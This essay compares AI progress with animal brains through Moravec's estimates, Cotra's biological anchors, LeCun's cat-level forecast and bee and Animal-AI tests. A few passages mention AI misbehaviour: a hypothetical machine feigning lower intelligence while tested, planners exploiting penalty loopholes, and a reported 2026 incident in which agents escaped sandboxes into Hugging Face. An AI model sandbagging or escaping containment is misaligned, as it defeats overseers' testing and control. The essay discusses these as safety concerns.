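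Robin Hanson suggested that the missing ingredient might be knowledge rather than a new principle. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he noted that progress had tracked hardware in fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the limit there. In other fields, researchers thought the limit was how much their programs knew, and Hanson saw no reason why faster chips should speed up that work. Moravec replied that computing power was still the "pacing factor" for AI, though he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous machines.

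Hanson's suggestion has held up better for robots. Language models could be trained on the vast amount of text on the internet, but no similar supply of data existed for touch, such as how a towel feels.

### How uncertain the brain figure is

Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power also rose. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his first estimate, written up in 1974, was 10^12 operations per second, which he got by comparing the brain's switching operations with those of computer circuits. In the 1980s he scaled up an estimate for the retina by the number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

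Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the 1998 exchange, got a figure a hundred times higher still. He counted about 10^14 links between small columns of cells in the cortex and assumed that each carries 100 signals a second, with one instruction per signal, which gives 10^16 instructions per second. He also doubted that the retina, a thin and highly specialised layer, could represent the cortex. Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than neuron count because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one of twice the size. He conceded that the retina might do more or less computation for its volume than average, and that he couldn't tell which way this biased his result.

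The uncertainty, from 10^12 to 10^16, is a factor of 10,000, nearly as large as the factor of 20,000 between lizard and human. A wrong conversion would shift every animal by the same factor, so their order would stay the same, but a particular computer could belong almost anywhere from lizard to human.

### The biological anchors forecast

The most influential use of animal brain sizes since Moravec is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, announced the forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

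She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the starting point was a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith of how much calculation the brain does. Each synapse, a connection between two nerve cells, fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of one to ten arithmetic operations. That gives roughly 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain. Activity inside the cell bodies should not dominate the total, since there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. Carlsmith's plausible range was 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

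Cotra then raised the figure by a couple of powers of ten because human designs are often less efficient than natural ones, as a camera is less efficient than an eye. She lowered it by one power of ten because a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does. The result was a model ten times the size of a human brain, performing 10^16 operations per second.

The animal comparisons helped set this adjustment. If a program does about as many operations per second as a honeybee's brain and is about as impressive as a honeybee, machine designers are getting roughly as much out of each operation as evolution did, and the brain figure needs little correction. If it is much less impressive despite doing as many operations, the figure has to go up. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra compared a honeybee with DeepMind's program for playing the strategy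 game StarCraft and judged them about equally impressive. The essay criticizes this comparison as unclear: "Impressive at what? Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?"

The question matters because the other evidence for the adjustment had little to do with AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), reader David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that it came from comparisons such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. These would have given about the same answer twenty years earlier or later, however good the learning algorithms were. The animal comparisons did depend on what AI could do in 2020, but they depended just as much on someone's opinion of how intelligent bees are.

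A brain-sized model still needs training, and training takes far more calculation than running the finished model for a moment. Cotra's main estimates have the form

C = F × D × H.

C is the total number of operations in training, and F is the number the model performs per second of experience, here 10^16. D is the number of examples it must learn from. H is the "horizon", the seconds of experience it needs before it can tell whether it did well. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word and might be years for starting a company. Astral Codex Ten gives C as about 10^30 times H, so dividing C by F and H puts D at about 10^14.

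Cotra also tried three approaches that do not start from a brain-sized network with an ordinary number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) lists her median for each approach and the weight she gave it.

| Anchor | Training takes as much calculation as | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain performs while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
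| Short horizon | a brain-sized model needs, with feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | a model needs if it has one parameter per byte of human DNA | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized model needs, with feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized model needs, with feedback after weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all ancestral animals with neurons performed | 10^41 | 10% |

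Cotra's evolution figure treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm, doing about 10^5 operations a second. Multiplying by 10^20 animals alive at a time and 10^16 seconds of evolution gives 10^41 operations. She kept the last 10% of her probability for the possibility that all of her anchors, including this one, were far too low. Combining the anchors with trends in computing prices, spending and algorithms, she put the chance of transformative AI by about 2050 at 50%.

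Her forecast used animal comparisons throughout but did not predict animal-level stages. She told Filan that AI might first learn everything a bee can do, then a fish, a bird and a primate. AI might just as well resemble a baby, then a toddler, then a schoolchild, or automate a tenth of a per cent of jobs one year and one per cent the next. She thought people were overconfident about which path progress would follow, and she chose brain size partly to avoid picking one.

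Karnofsky, a co-head of the same foundation, nevertheless took the animal comparisons as support for the forecast in his summary, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). Large models before 2020 were around the size of a honeybee's brain, and GPT-3 was somewhat smaller than a mouse's. That would explain how AI could have been so unimpressive ten years earlier and still be within a few decades of transforming the world. He also suggested comparing models with animals of the same brain size as an ongoing check on the forecast. If the models turn out more capable, the forecast overestimates the model size needed, and if they turn out less capable, it underestimates it.

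### One model, several animals

That check requires knowing which animals' brains are the same size as a given model. Karnofsky follows Cotra in equating parameters with synapses, since most parameters set the strength of a connection between two artificial neurons. But one can also count neurons or operations per second. The choice of measure can greatly change which animals a model matches, as it does for GPT-3.

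| What one counts | GPT-3 | Animal | GPT-3's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 4.7 million | honeybee: about 1 million | five honeybees |
| Connections | 175 billion | mouse: about 1 trillion | a sixth of a mouse |
| Operations per second, by Cotra's conversion | 1.4 trillion | mouse: 1 to 10 trillion | a seventh of a mouse to one and a half mice |
| Operations per second, by Moravec's conversion | 1.4 trillion | cat: about 1.5 trillion | one cat |

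The neurons here are the units in GPT-3's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its parameters. The operation counts assume two operations per parameter for each word and a speed of four words a second, about as fast as a person reads. The cat's figure comes from applying Moravec's rule to a 30-gram brain. If GPT-3 processed forty words a second, its computing power would match that of ten cats, but it would be no more intelligent.

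The StarCraft program has the same problem. It matched a honeybee in operations per second but had only about 10^8 parameters, roughly a tenth of the number of synapses in a honeybee's brain.

In a 2024 interview quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), LeCun compares language models with a cat by counting connections. He says a house cat has about 800 million neurons with 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections, and that the largest language models have about as many parameters. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, but the interviewer mentions reports that it consists of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. LeCun says, "So maybe we are at the size of a cat," and asks why the systems aren't as smart as one.

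This figure for a cat is hard to reconcile with the usual one for a mouse. Karnofsky takes a figure of a trillion synapses for a house mouse from Wikipedia, so LeCun's cat would have only 1.6 times as many connections as a mouse, in a brain some seventy times heavier. At least one of the numbers must be badly wrong. GPT-4 is also smaller if measured by operations instead of parameters, because a model of this type normally uses only some of its parts for each word. If it uses two of the eight parts, it performs as many operations per word as a model with 440 billion parameters, which is about a quarter of the number of connections in LeCun's cat.

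Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, objects to equating synapses with a language model's parameters, because a synapse, together with the branching cells it joins, is a much more complicated system than a single parameter. He thinks this complexity probably matters but doesn't know how much. Readers of the post added that a cat's brain uses much of its capacity for seeing, hearing and moving, none of which a language model has to do.

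LeCun uses this calculation to argue that AI must lack "something conceptually big", because a language model the size of a cat's brain isn't as smart as a cat. But the same facts are just as good a reason to stop comparing sizes. As Liberman remarks, cats can't summarise the news. A cat-sized model is far ahead of a cat in some abilities and far behind in others, so Karnofsky's check gives opposite results depending on which abilities one compares.

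Measured by number of connections, AI did pass through the animal levels in order. It went from roughly a honeybee's number in 2019 to a sizeable fraction of a mouse's in 2020 and, if the reports about GPT-4 are right, to that of LeCun's cat in 2023. These stages lasted a few years at most and barely showed in the models' behaviour; GPT-3, for example, did not act like a mouse. Growth in size guarantees this sequence, because a quantity that rises smoothly passes through every value on the way, but it does not guarantee that people will learn from a mouse-sized model how to handle a dog-sized one.

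### Size as a budget

Karnofsky defends the hardware measure more modestly. He says that a larger network can learn more complex tasks and costs more to train, so size roughly limits what training could achieve. He does not claim that a mouse-sized model will be as clever as a mouse. A model too small for a task will fail at it no matter how long it trains, and even a large enough model may fail without suitable data.

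This version is much more plausible, and it explains why a badly trained cat-sized model can be worse than a cat at everything. But it can no longer be used to predict what a machine of a given size can do. The essay *Biological Anchors* illustrates the danger of relying on size with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The moon travels through space, so he measures it and extrapolates the growth of ocean liners to find when they will be as big. His trend may be accurate, but it doesn't answer his question because ships weren't kept out of space by their size.

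Size is at least relevant for brains and AI, because larger models trained on more data have been more capable. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, gives Cotra considerable credit for relying on this. Progress since 2020 came largely from more compute and was smooth enough to measure. Her forecasts of spending and the price of compute were also close. Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to make her calculation irrelevant, but the retrospective reports no sign of one so far.

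The large error was in the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year. The actual rate for leading models was about 200% a year, which means efficiency tripled annually. According to the retrospective, algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

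Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. In 2020, effective compute was about twelve powers of ten short of what training a transformative model would take. Closing that gap would take about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold annual growth, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. The analyst John Crox put the observed rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which builds on Cotra's, and got 2030 for artificial general intelligence.

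The same arithmetic shows why the retrospective is such weak evidence on whether the animal comparisons were right. If Cotra's brain-based estimate of the training requirement were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the forecast date would move by less than four years at the growth rate she expected, and by about two at the rate that occurred. Her forecast could therefore hold up even if she had matched a system to the wrong animal. The retrospective also finds that dropping every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result.

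*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply posted the same month, treats this robustness as a fault. It argues that if a method produces an estimate based almost entirely on nematodes, its other estimates are suspect too, even if the silly ones at either end cancel out. The reply compares Cotra to an economist whose growth forecast allows for both the Second Coming and the arrival of helpful aliens. This is unfair to the brain-sized anchors, which at least describe something developers were trying to build. But the reply is right that an average of many guesses can look sensible even when none of them has a tested connection to what is being forecast.

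The reply's other objection is a stronger argument against measuring AI by size. It cites Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-5 took about 5 × 10^25 operations, against about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, whereas earlier generations of GPT had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from letting the model calculate for longer before it answers, which makes it more capable without adding parameters. Better algorithms have a similar effect. If they improve threefold each year, a training run in 2025 achieved as much as one with about 240 times as much calculation in 2020. A machine that stayed the size of a mouse's brain over those five years would therefore have become far more capable without moving up the scale.

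## The argument that cat-level machines come first

LeCun's forecast of cat-level machines is about what a machine can do, so it doesn't depend on how many connections a cat's brain has. He explained it in March 2024, while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The interview lasts more than two hours, but his argument can be summarized in five steps.

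1. Intelligent behaviour takes four abilities: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning.
2. Animals have these abilities and acquire them without language.
3. Language models have none of them, or have them only in a very primitive form.
4. Engineers will therefore have to build a different kind of machine, and the first ones that work will be about as smart as a cat or a parrot.
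5. People will improve these machines gradually and learn to put guardrails in them along the way, so superhuman AI is "not going to be an event".

If the first three steps are true, language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence. LeCun's further conclusion, that the alternative has to start at cat level, follows only if all four abilities are weak when they first appear together in one machine.

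LeCun told Fridman in the same interview that no single number can measure intelligence. He said orangutans are smarter than people at many of the things that keep them alive in a forest. This seems hard to reconcile with a forecast that ranks machines against cats. He probably means that a cat-level machine would have every component of human intelligence in a weaker form, and that later machines of the same design would have stronger versions. One can rank those machines against each other without ranking all minds on one scale.

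LeCun now calls the goal "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, meaning the kind of intelligence that people and animals have, whatever its level. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google executive, he says that current systems don't come close to it in understanding the physical world or in planning. His new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build it and raised a reported one billion dollars in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

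### World models and planning

A world model, in LeCun's sense, takes the present state of the world and an action that the machine might perform, and predicts the state that would follow. In symbols, with s for a state and a for an action,

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)).

A machine that has learned f can try out actions without performing them. To make a plan, it searches for the sequence of n actions that minimises

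C(s(n)) + G(s(1)) + … + G(s(n)),

where C measures how far the final state is from the goal and G is a penalty for any state that breaks a rule. For a robot fetching a glass of water, C would fall as the glass got closer to the person and G would rise sharply if the glass tipped. LeCun wants to put the guardrails in terms like G. He thinks such "objective-driven" systems would be controllable because they can produce an answer only by minimising the whole expression.

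The hard part is learning f. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, nothing in the earlier frames determines the texture of the carpet about to come into view. LeCun says he and his colleagues spent about ten years training systems to fill in missing parts of images and videos, and he calls the result "a complete failure".

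LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts abstract descriptions instead of pixels. One part of the network turns camera input into these descriptions, and another part predicts one description from another. Training favors descriptions that keep whatever helps with prediction and drop the rest. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position of each molecule.

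Long plans also need several levels of detail. LeCun's example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris, which nobody plans muscle by muscle. The traveller decides to go to the airport, then to find a taxi, then to stand up, and works out the details on the way. In 2024 LeCun said that nobody knew how to train a machine to find such levels for itself. He expected the full set of abilities to take "at least a decade and probably much more".

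### Moravec's paradox

LeCun's favourite evidence that language models lack something is Moravec's paradox. Computers can play chess and solve integrals, which people find hard, but struggle to pick up an object, which people find easy. Moravec argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect perception and movement, while abstract thought is recent, and people find it hard because their brains are not very good at it.

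In LeCun's version of the argument, language models can pass the bar exam but cannot learn to drive in twenty hours, as a 17-year-old can. They also cannot clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn on the first try. He concludes that they lack some way of learning that people have.

Moravec's paradox is a good reason not to infer general intelligence from exam results, but it also counts against the prediction that cat-level machines will come first. If reasoning is easier for machines than perception, they should reach human level at reasoning before they reach a cat's level at getting around a house, as Moravec expected.

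Cat-level machines would have to come first only if a machine had to master the physical world before it could reason well. LeCun holds a similar view. He told Fridman that intelligence cannot appear without "some grounding in some reality", though he accepts that the reality could be a simulation.

### A four-year-old's eyes

LeCun argues for the need for grounding by comparing the data a language model is trained on with the data a child takes in through sight. A large language model in 2024 was trained on about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words), at about two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second.

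- Text: 10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes.
- Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 10^15 bytes.

The child has taken in more than fifty times as much data as the text contains, even though reading the text would take a person 170,000 years at eight hours a day. LeCun infers that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world.

The ratio is sensitive to the estimates used. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, an annotated selection from the transcript, cites an estimate that the two optic nerves together carry about 2 million bytes a second, which reduces the child's data advantage to about sixfold. It also mentions a public dataset of 30 trillion tokens, or 6 × 10^13 bytes. With both corrections, the advantage is about twofold.

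A more basic objection is that raw bytes are not the same as useful information. Fridman suggested to LeCun that language is already heavily compressed. The sentence "Objects fall when nothing holds them up" takes about 40 bytes, and by LeCun's estimate the optic nerve carries that much in two millionths of a second. Yet the sentence states something that infants take most of a year to work out. LeCun replied that language only approximately describes what people perceive, and that people can talk so briefly because they share an experience of the world that language models lack. This partly answers the objection, since the sentence doesn't teach anyone to catch a falling glass.

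LeCun's own research makes the byte count hard to defend. If a good learner has to discard details like the texture of the carpet, most of the 10^15 bytes contribute nothing to what the child learns. That is also not much data for a computer, since it would fit on a few dozen large hard drives. If the amount of visual data were the obstacle, training on video would probably have overcome it during the ten years LeCun spent trying. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn to reason. LeCun can answer that touch has a similar bandwidth, but then the byte count has little to do with vision in particular.

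Seeing and handling things still teaches skills that text describes badly. This weaker claim is a reason to expect language models to be bad at loading dishwashers, but it gives no reason to expect them to be bad at mathematics.

### The missing abilities in late 2026

In 2024 LeCun said that language models "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan". On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, describes months of expert guidance and argues that current AI could not have found the proof on its own. That may be right, and it suggests that a person still supplied some of the high-level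 planning, but Claude's part in the proof is still evidence against the claim that these systems can't reason.

The comparison is less clear for memory. Snider (2026) says in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that the proof fills about 175,000 files and that Claude can work unsupervised for weeks at a time. A system working on that scale has to store its results and find them later, which is a kind of lasting memory. It differs from an animal's memory because the system can keep its notes in files without changing the network that reads them.

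LeCun had a mathematical reason for expecting long pieces of work to fail. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token has some chance e of taking the answer off course. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still on course is

(1 − e)^n.

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying on course, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun acknowledged was "a very strong assumption".

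The Riemann proof shows how much depends on being able to check work and retry. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, gives its length as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Even if a model averaged only one uncorrected error per million lines, its chance of writing all 17 million without a mistake would be about one in 24 million. The checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the model can then try again. Tests do the same for software, though less reliably. A robot that drops a glass, however, can't try again with the same glass.

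By 2026 LeCun had refined his position. In his conversation with Manyika, he distinguishes "pure" language models from systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second component to pick the best. He says the second kind do search for solutions, but in a very primitive way, because they search through text instead of abstract descriptions of the world. He was partly vindicated, since he had long argued that next-word prediction would not be enough by itself, and developers did add search and checking to language models. But the resulting systems can do days of software work. Developers did not have to build a new kind of machine first, and no cat-level machine appeared on the way.

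LeCun's strongest evidence still comes from the physical world. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", an odd sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*). Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers for years, but they run on specialised systems with vastly more than twenty hours of practice, and LeCun's complaint has always been about how quickly a machine can learn.

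### Skipped stages or a path not yet taken

On one reading of this record, AI bypassed the animal stages. Systems proved open theorems before any machine could match a cat in an unfamiliar house, so AI did not develop in the order LeCun predicted.

LeCun can reply that the progression through animal levels hasn't started yet. He told Manyika that AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" before it reaches anything like AMI. If he is right, language models are useful tools but not steps toward AMI, much like chess programs before them, and their success in mathematics is not evidence about whether AMI will reach the level of a cat first.

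This reply is consistent, but it makes the forecast much less useful, because the forecast now covers only one kind of AI and leaves out the kind that companies are deploying. The reply also weakens LeCun's estimate of a decade or more. Research on world models is largely mathematics and programming, so systems that are good at both could speed it up. AMI might then go from cat level to human level faster than he expects, even if every stage occurs in the order he gives.

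A cat-level stage may also never occur. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a reader supposes that a fully human-like AI needs three traits, A, B and C, and that engineers achieve them one at a time while continuing to improve the earlier ones. By the time C reaches human level, A and B are already far beyond that level. If physical understanding comes last, the first machine with all four of LeCun's abilities will already be superb at mathematics when it learns to clear a table, so its overall abilities will not be comparable to a cat's.

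LeCun doubts that vision can easily be added to language models. He told Fridman that the existing ways of feeding images into them are "basically hacks" and that the resulting systems don't really understand intuitive physics. If he is right, engineers will have to start again from video, and something with roughly a cat's abilities could well come first. A good test will be whether robots get their physical skills from extended language models or from separate systems that start without language.

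### What a cat-level machine could teach

If a cat-level machine does arrive first, LeCun expects people to learn from it as engineers learned from jet engines. He told Fridman that airliners with only two engines can now fly halfway round the world because of decades of fine-tuning, not because anyone discovered a general principle of turbojet safety. He also said that engine makers have no separate group for safety, because a better turbojet is also a safer one. He expects designers of AI guardrails to make mistakes and fix them, and he called it "ridiculous" to think that a slight mistake would kill everyone.

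The analogy leaves out some reasons why engines became safe. Independent regulators require proof that an engine can lose a fan blade at full power without throwing it through the casing. Engineers can run an engine on a test stand until it breaks, and it won't behave better because they are watching. An AI might, as in Yudkowsky's example of a machine that spends a year pretending to be less intelligent than it is. An engine failure also destroys one aircraft at worst, so engineers always have another chance to get the design right.

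Some lessons from a cat-level machine would probably carry over. Engineers could find out whether a planner exploits loopholes in its penalties, for instance by refusing to pick up the glass so that it never spills it. But the guardrails LeCun mentioned to Fridman were to obey humans unless doing so would hurt other humans. A machine with a cat's understanding couldn't follow a complicated instruction, let alone judge whether carrying it out would hurt someone else. It also couldn't write software, persuade an employee to break a rule, or guess that it was being tested. Engineers would meet these problems only later, in machines much closer to human level.

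Even the lessons that carry over apply only to machines of LeCun's own design. He told Fridman that people who call language models uncontrollable are right, so the protection he describes does not cover the systems already in use.

Events in 2026 tested his learning process on language-based agents. In July, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun blames people for this and similar incidents. He says the agents did what OpenAI had asked, but the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He calls the incidents "totally preventable".

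This partly supports him. The agents were not powerful enough to do irreparable damage, and Snider mentions security procedures that developers added afterwards. But developers already had years of practice with weaker agents when the sandboxes failed. If the failure was so easy to prevent, people had not learned from the earlier stages.

LeCun's second line of defence is for many well-behaved AIs to police the few that go wrong. This requires that nobody gets far ahead, and he argues that breakthroughs spread quickly because researchers change employers and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. That may hold over a year or two, but a company can be ahead of everyone else for shorter periods. Häggström (2026) points out in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Alpöge's proof came from a model that Anthropic had not released.

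Snider thinks the order in which AI gained its abilities may be lucky. AI became superhuman at research before it gained broad autonomy in the real world, so people might use it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend, while its power to act is still limited. One commenter asks how weeks of unsupervised research differ from autonomy, and another objects that the plan works only if alignment can be solved. Still, if Snider is right, a machine that can do mathematics but not housework gives people a better chance to prepare than a cat-level machine would, because it can help them prepare.

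### Waiting for an alarm

Learning from a stage also requires people to recognise it and act. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no event before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make them do so together. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

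If three students each had an independent 75% chance of responding, at least one would respond in 98% of groups. In the experiment, someone responded in three groups out of eight. Yudkowsky argues that each student tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and so sees only other people looking calm. He points out that visible smoke is a more reliable sign of fire than an alarm, which is often false. People leave when an alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

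He saw no equivalent for AGI, and thought that people who planned to start work when it was clearly close were really planning to do nothing. Borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he wrote that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people who wait for an alarm will, at best, act too late to help much.

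Another comment on the essay explains why forecasts may not provide the alarm either. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If AGI depends on a single breakthrough, its expected date may likewise not get any closer until it happens. Stages would help, because if AGI takes four successive breakthroughs, each with a 1-in-20 chance per year, the expected wait starts at 80 years and falls by 20 with each one. That supports LeCun, who thinks several are still to come. But after the third breakthrough the expected wait is 20 years again, and the last one comes with no more warning than a single breakthrough would.

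The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has argued that warning signs, which he calls "canaries", will appear before AGI. A critical reply, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objects that these signs help only if they come well before AGI does.

The Riemann proof has since tested whether people would at least agree that a warning sign had appeared. Yudkowsky had named the problem as a danger sign well before November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was the challenge people had most often named in advance, and that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. He compares the result to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but shows that the process works.

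Even so, responses differed widely. Marcus denied that the proof meant AGI had arrived, Snider thought it was good news for safety, and LeCun made his remark about driving. Wang treated it as a warning. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him saying that society should not accept a "handover" to AI and that the industry should leave its "default path". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, recounts with some exasperation that within a week a colleague claimed AI lacks real creativity because it has never thought of a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis.

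Yudkowsky predicted roughly this, but warning signs may still be useful. Another reader of his essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. A company or regulator could likewise decide in advance what it will do when AI passes a particular test, and then do it without waiting for everyone to agree. The test could be a proof, a piece of software or a robot's performance in an unfamiliar kitchen.

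A cat-level robot might still be a better warning than a 17-million-line proof, because anyone could watch it work. One reader in the same discussion suggested that talking home robots would make people uneasy and so change public attitudes. But a robot with only a cat's abilities wouldn't talk, and people who already use AI to do mathematics might see it as a clumsy household appliance.

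## Machines tested on animal tasks or modelled on animals

"Animal-level" can also describe behaviour. In this sense a machine is at a mouse's level if it can do what a mouse does, whatever the size of its network. A mouse finds food, builds a nest, feeds its young and keeps away from cats, and no machine does all of that. Researchers have therefore compared machines with animals on single tasks or on sets of tasks borrowed from animal psychology.

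### Honeybees and image classifiers

In a post on the forum LessWrong, guicost, an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested the claim that vision programs are about as capable as bees when they use similar amounts of compute. Cotra's forecast relied partly on this claim. The choice of task matters a great deal in such comparisons. By the same kind of accounting, a person uses a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer to add two numbers, which reveals very little about either. The post uses few-shot classification, which means sorting new images into categories after seeing only a few examples of each.

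The bee data come from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who used a maze with three chambers. A bee entering the maze saw a sample picture, flew through a hole into the second chamber, and looked through a transparent wall at four more pictures. Each had a tube beside it, but only the one by the matching picture led to sugar water. The bees practised on identical pictures for three days, with about 80 rewarded visits each. The experimenters then used new pictures, so a bee shown one landscape had to choose a different landscape over two kinds of flower and a plant stem.

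The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They had done no better with identical pictures, so poor eyesight probably limited them. guicost estimated that each picture looked to them like a 20-by-20-pixel image.

The machine was a 2019 image classifier that chose correctly among five categories 72.8% of the time, given one example of each and images of 32 by 32 pixels. The bees scored 60% among four categories, which is roughly equivalent to 55% among five. Other classifiers scored up to about 90%, but guicost picked this one because it was the closest to the bees.

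The compute estimate has two parts.

- Bee: about 4 × 10^9 operations per second in the third of the brain that handles most vision and learning, times 5 seconds per choice, gives 2 × 10^10 operations.
- Classifier: about 2 × 10^7 operations per image.

The classifier therefore needed about 1,000 times less computation. This ratio is sensitive to the assumption that a bee takes five seconds to decide, a figure guicost chose "somewhat arbitrarily". If a bee decides in half a second, the ratio falls to about 100. About three quarters of the bee's total also comes from the computation that determines whether each neuron fires, which Cotra treated as minor in the human brain. Without it, the ratio would be about 250.

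The bees did better than the classifier on learning. They needed orders of magnitude fewer practice tasks, and they moved from matching identical pictures to matching categories without any training in categories. But evolution may have given them some useful knowledge in advance, and nobody can remove it to make the test fair.

guicost had further doubts, mainly that a bee's brain does many other things while the classifier does only this one. One reader suggested correcting for this with a factor of about 50, which would reduce the classifier's advantage to about twentyfold. The same reader wondered whether the bees knew the answer more often than 60% of the time but sometimes just wanted to land somewhere else. Another pointed out that the comparison counts the cost of running the classifier but not of training it, which takes most of the computation.

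In the study, the classifier matched a bee at sorting small pictures. But it could not have flown through the maze to look at them, so it was far below a bee's level overall.

### An arena built from animal tests

A varied set of tests gives a better picture of an ability profile. Animal psychologists have designed many tests that an animal can't easily pass without the skill in question. In a detour test, for example, food lies behind a barrier or inside a transparent cylinder, and the animal has to move away from the food to reach it. To test whether an animal knows that hidden objects still exist, experimenters move something behind a screen and watch where the animal looks for it. Chicks can pass this test when they are a few days old.

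*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated arena that recreates such tests. A program controls a ball-shaped agent that sees the arena as pixels and can only turn or move forwards and backwards. The agent earns points by touching green and yellow spheres, which stand for food. There are 300 tasks with three variants each, or 900 in all.

In the 2019 competition, 60 teams had four months to train agents. They knew which objects might appear but not what the tests would be, so they could not train on the tests themselves. The organisers also wrote a very simple agent that steers towards pixels the colour of food and away from those the colour of dangerous objects. The table compares this agent's scores with the highest score any entry achieved on each type of test.

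| Type of test | Simple agent passed | Best entry passed |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two visible options | 72.5% | 88.4% |
| Maze with several arms | 7.4% | 51.9% |
| Falling or supported food | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Detour around a barrier | 0% | 31.1% |
| Finding food by ruling out other places | 0% | 25.9% |
| Food that moves out of sight | 0% | 25.6% |
| Simple tools | 0.8% | 9.5% |

The agents did well when they could see the food and go straight to it, and badly when they had to work something out. Results also varied between tests that look similar. The organisers' results page, Animal-AI Olympics, shows that three entries passed all nine tests in a T-shaped maze, while the best entries passed nine of the 18 tests that required escaping from a confined space to reach food.

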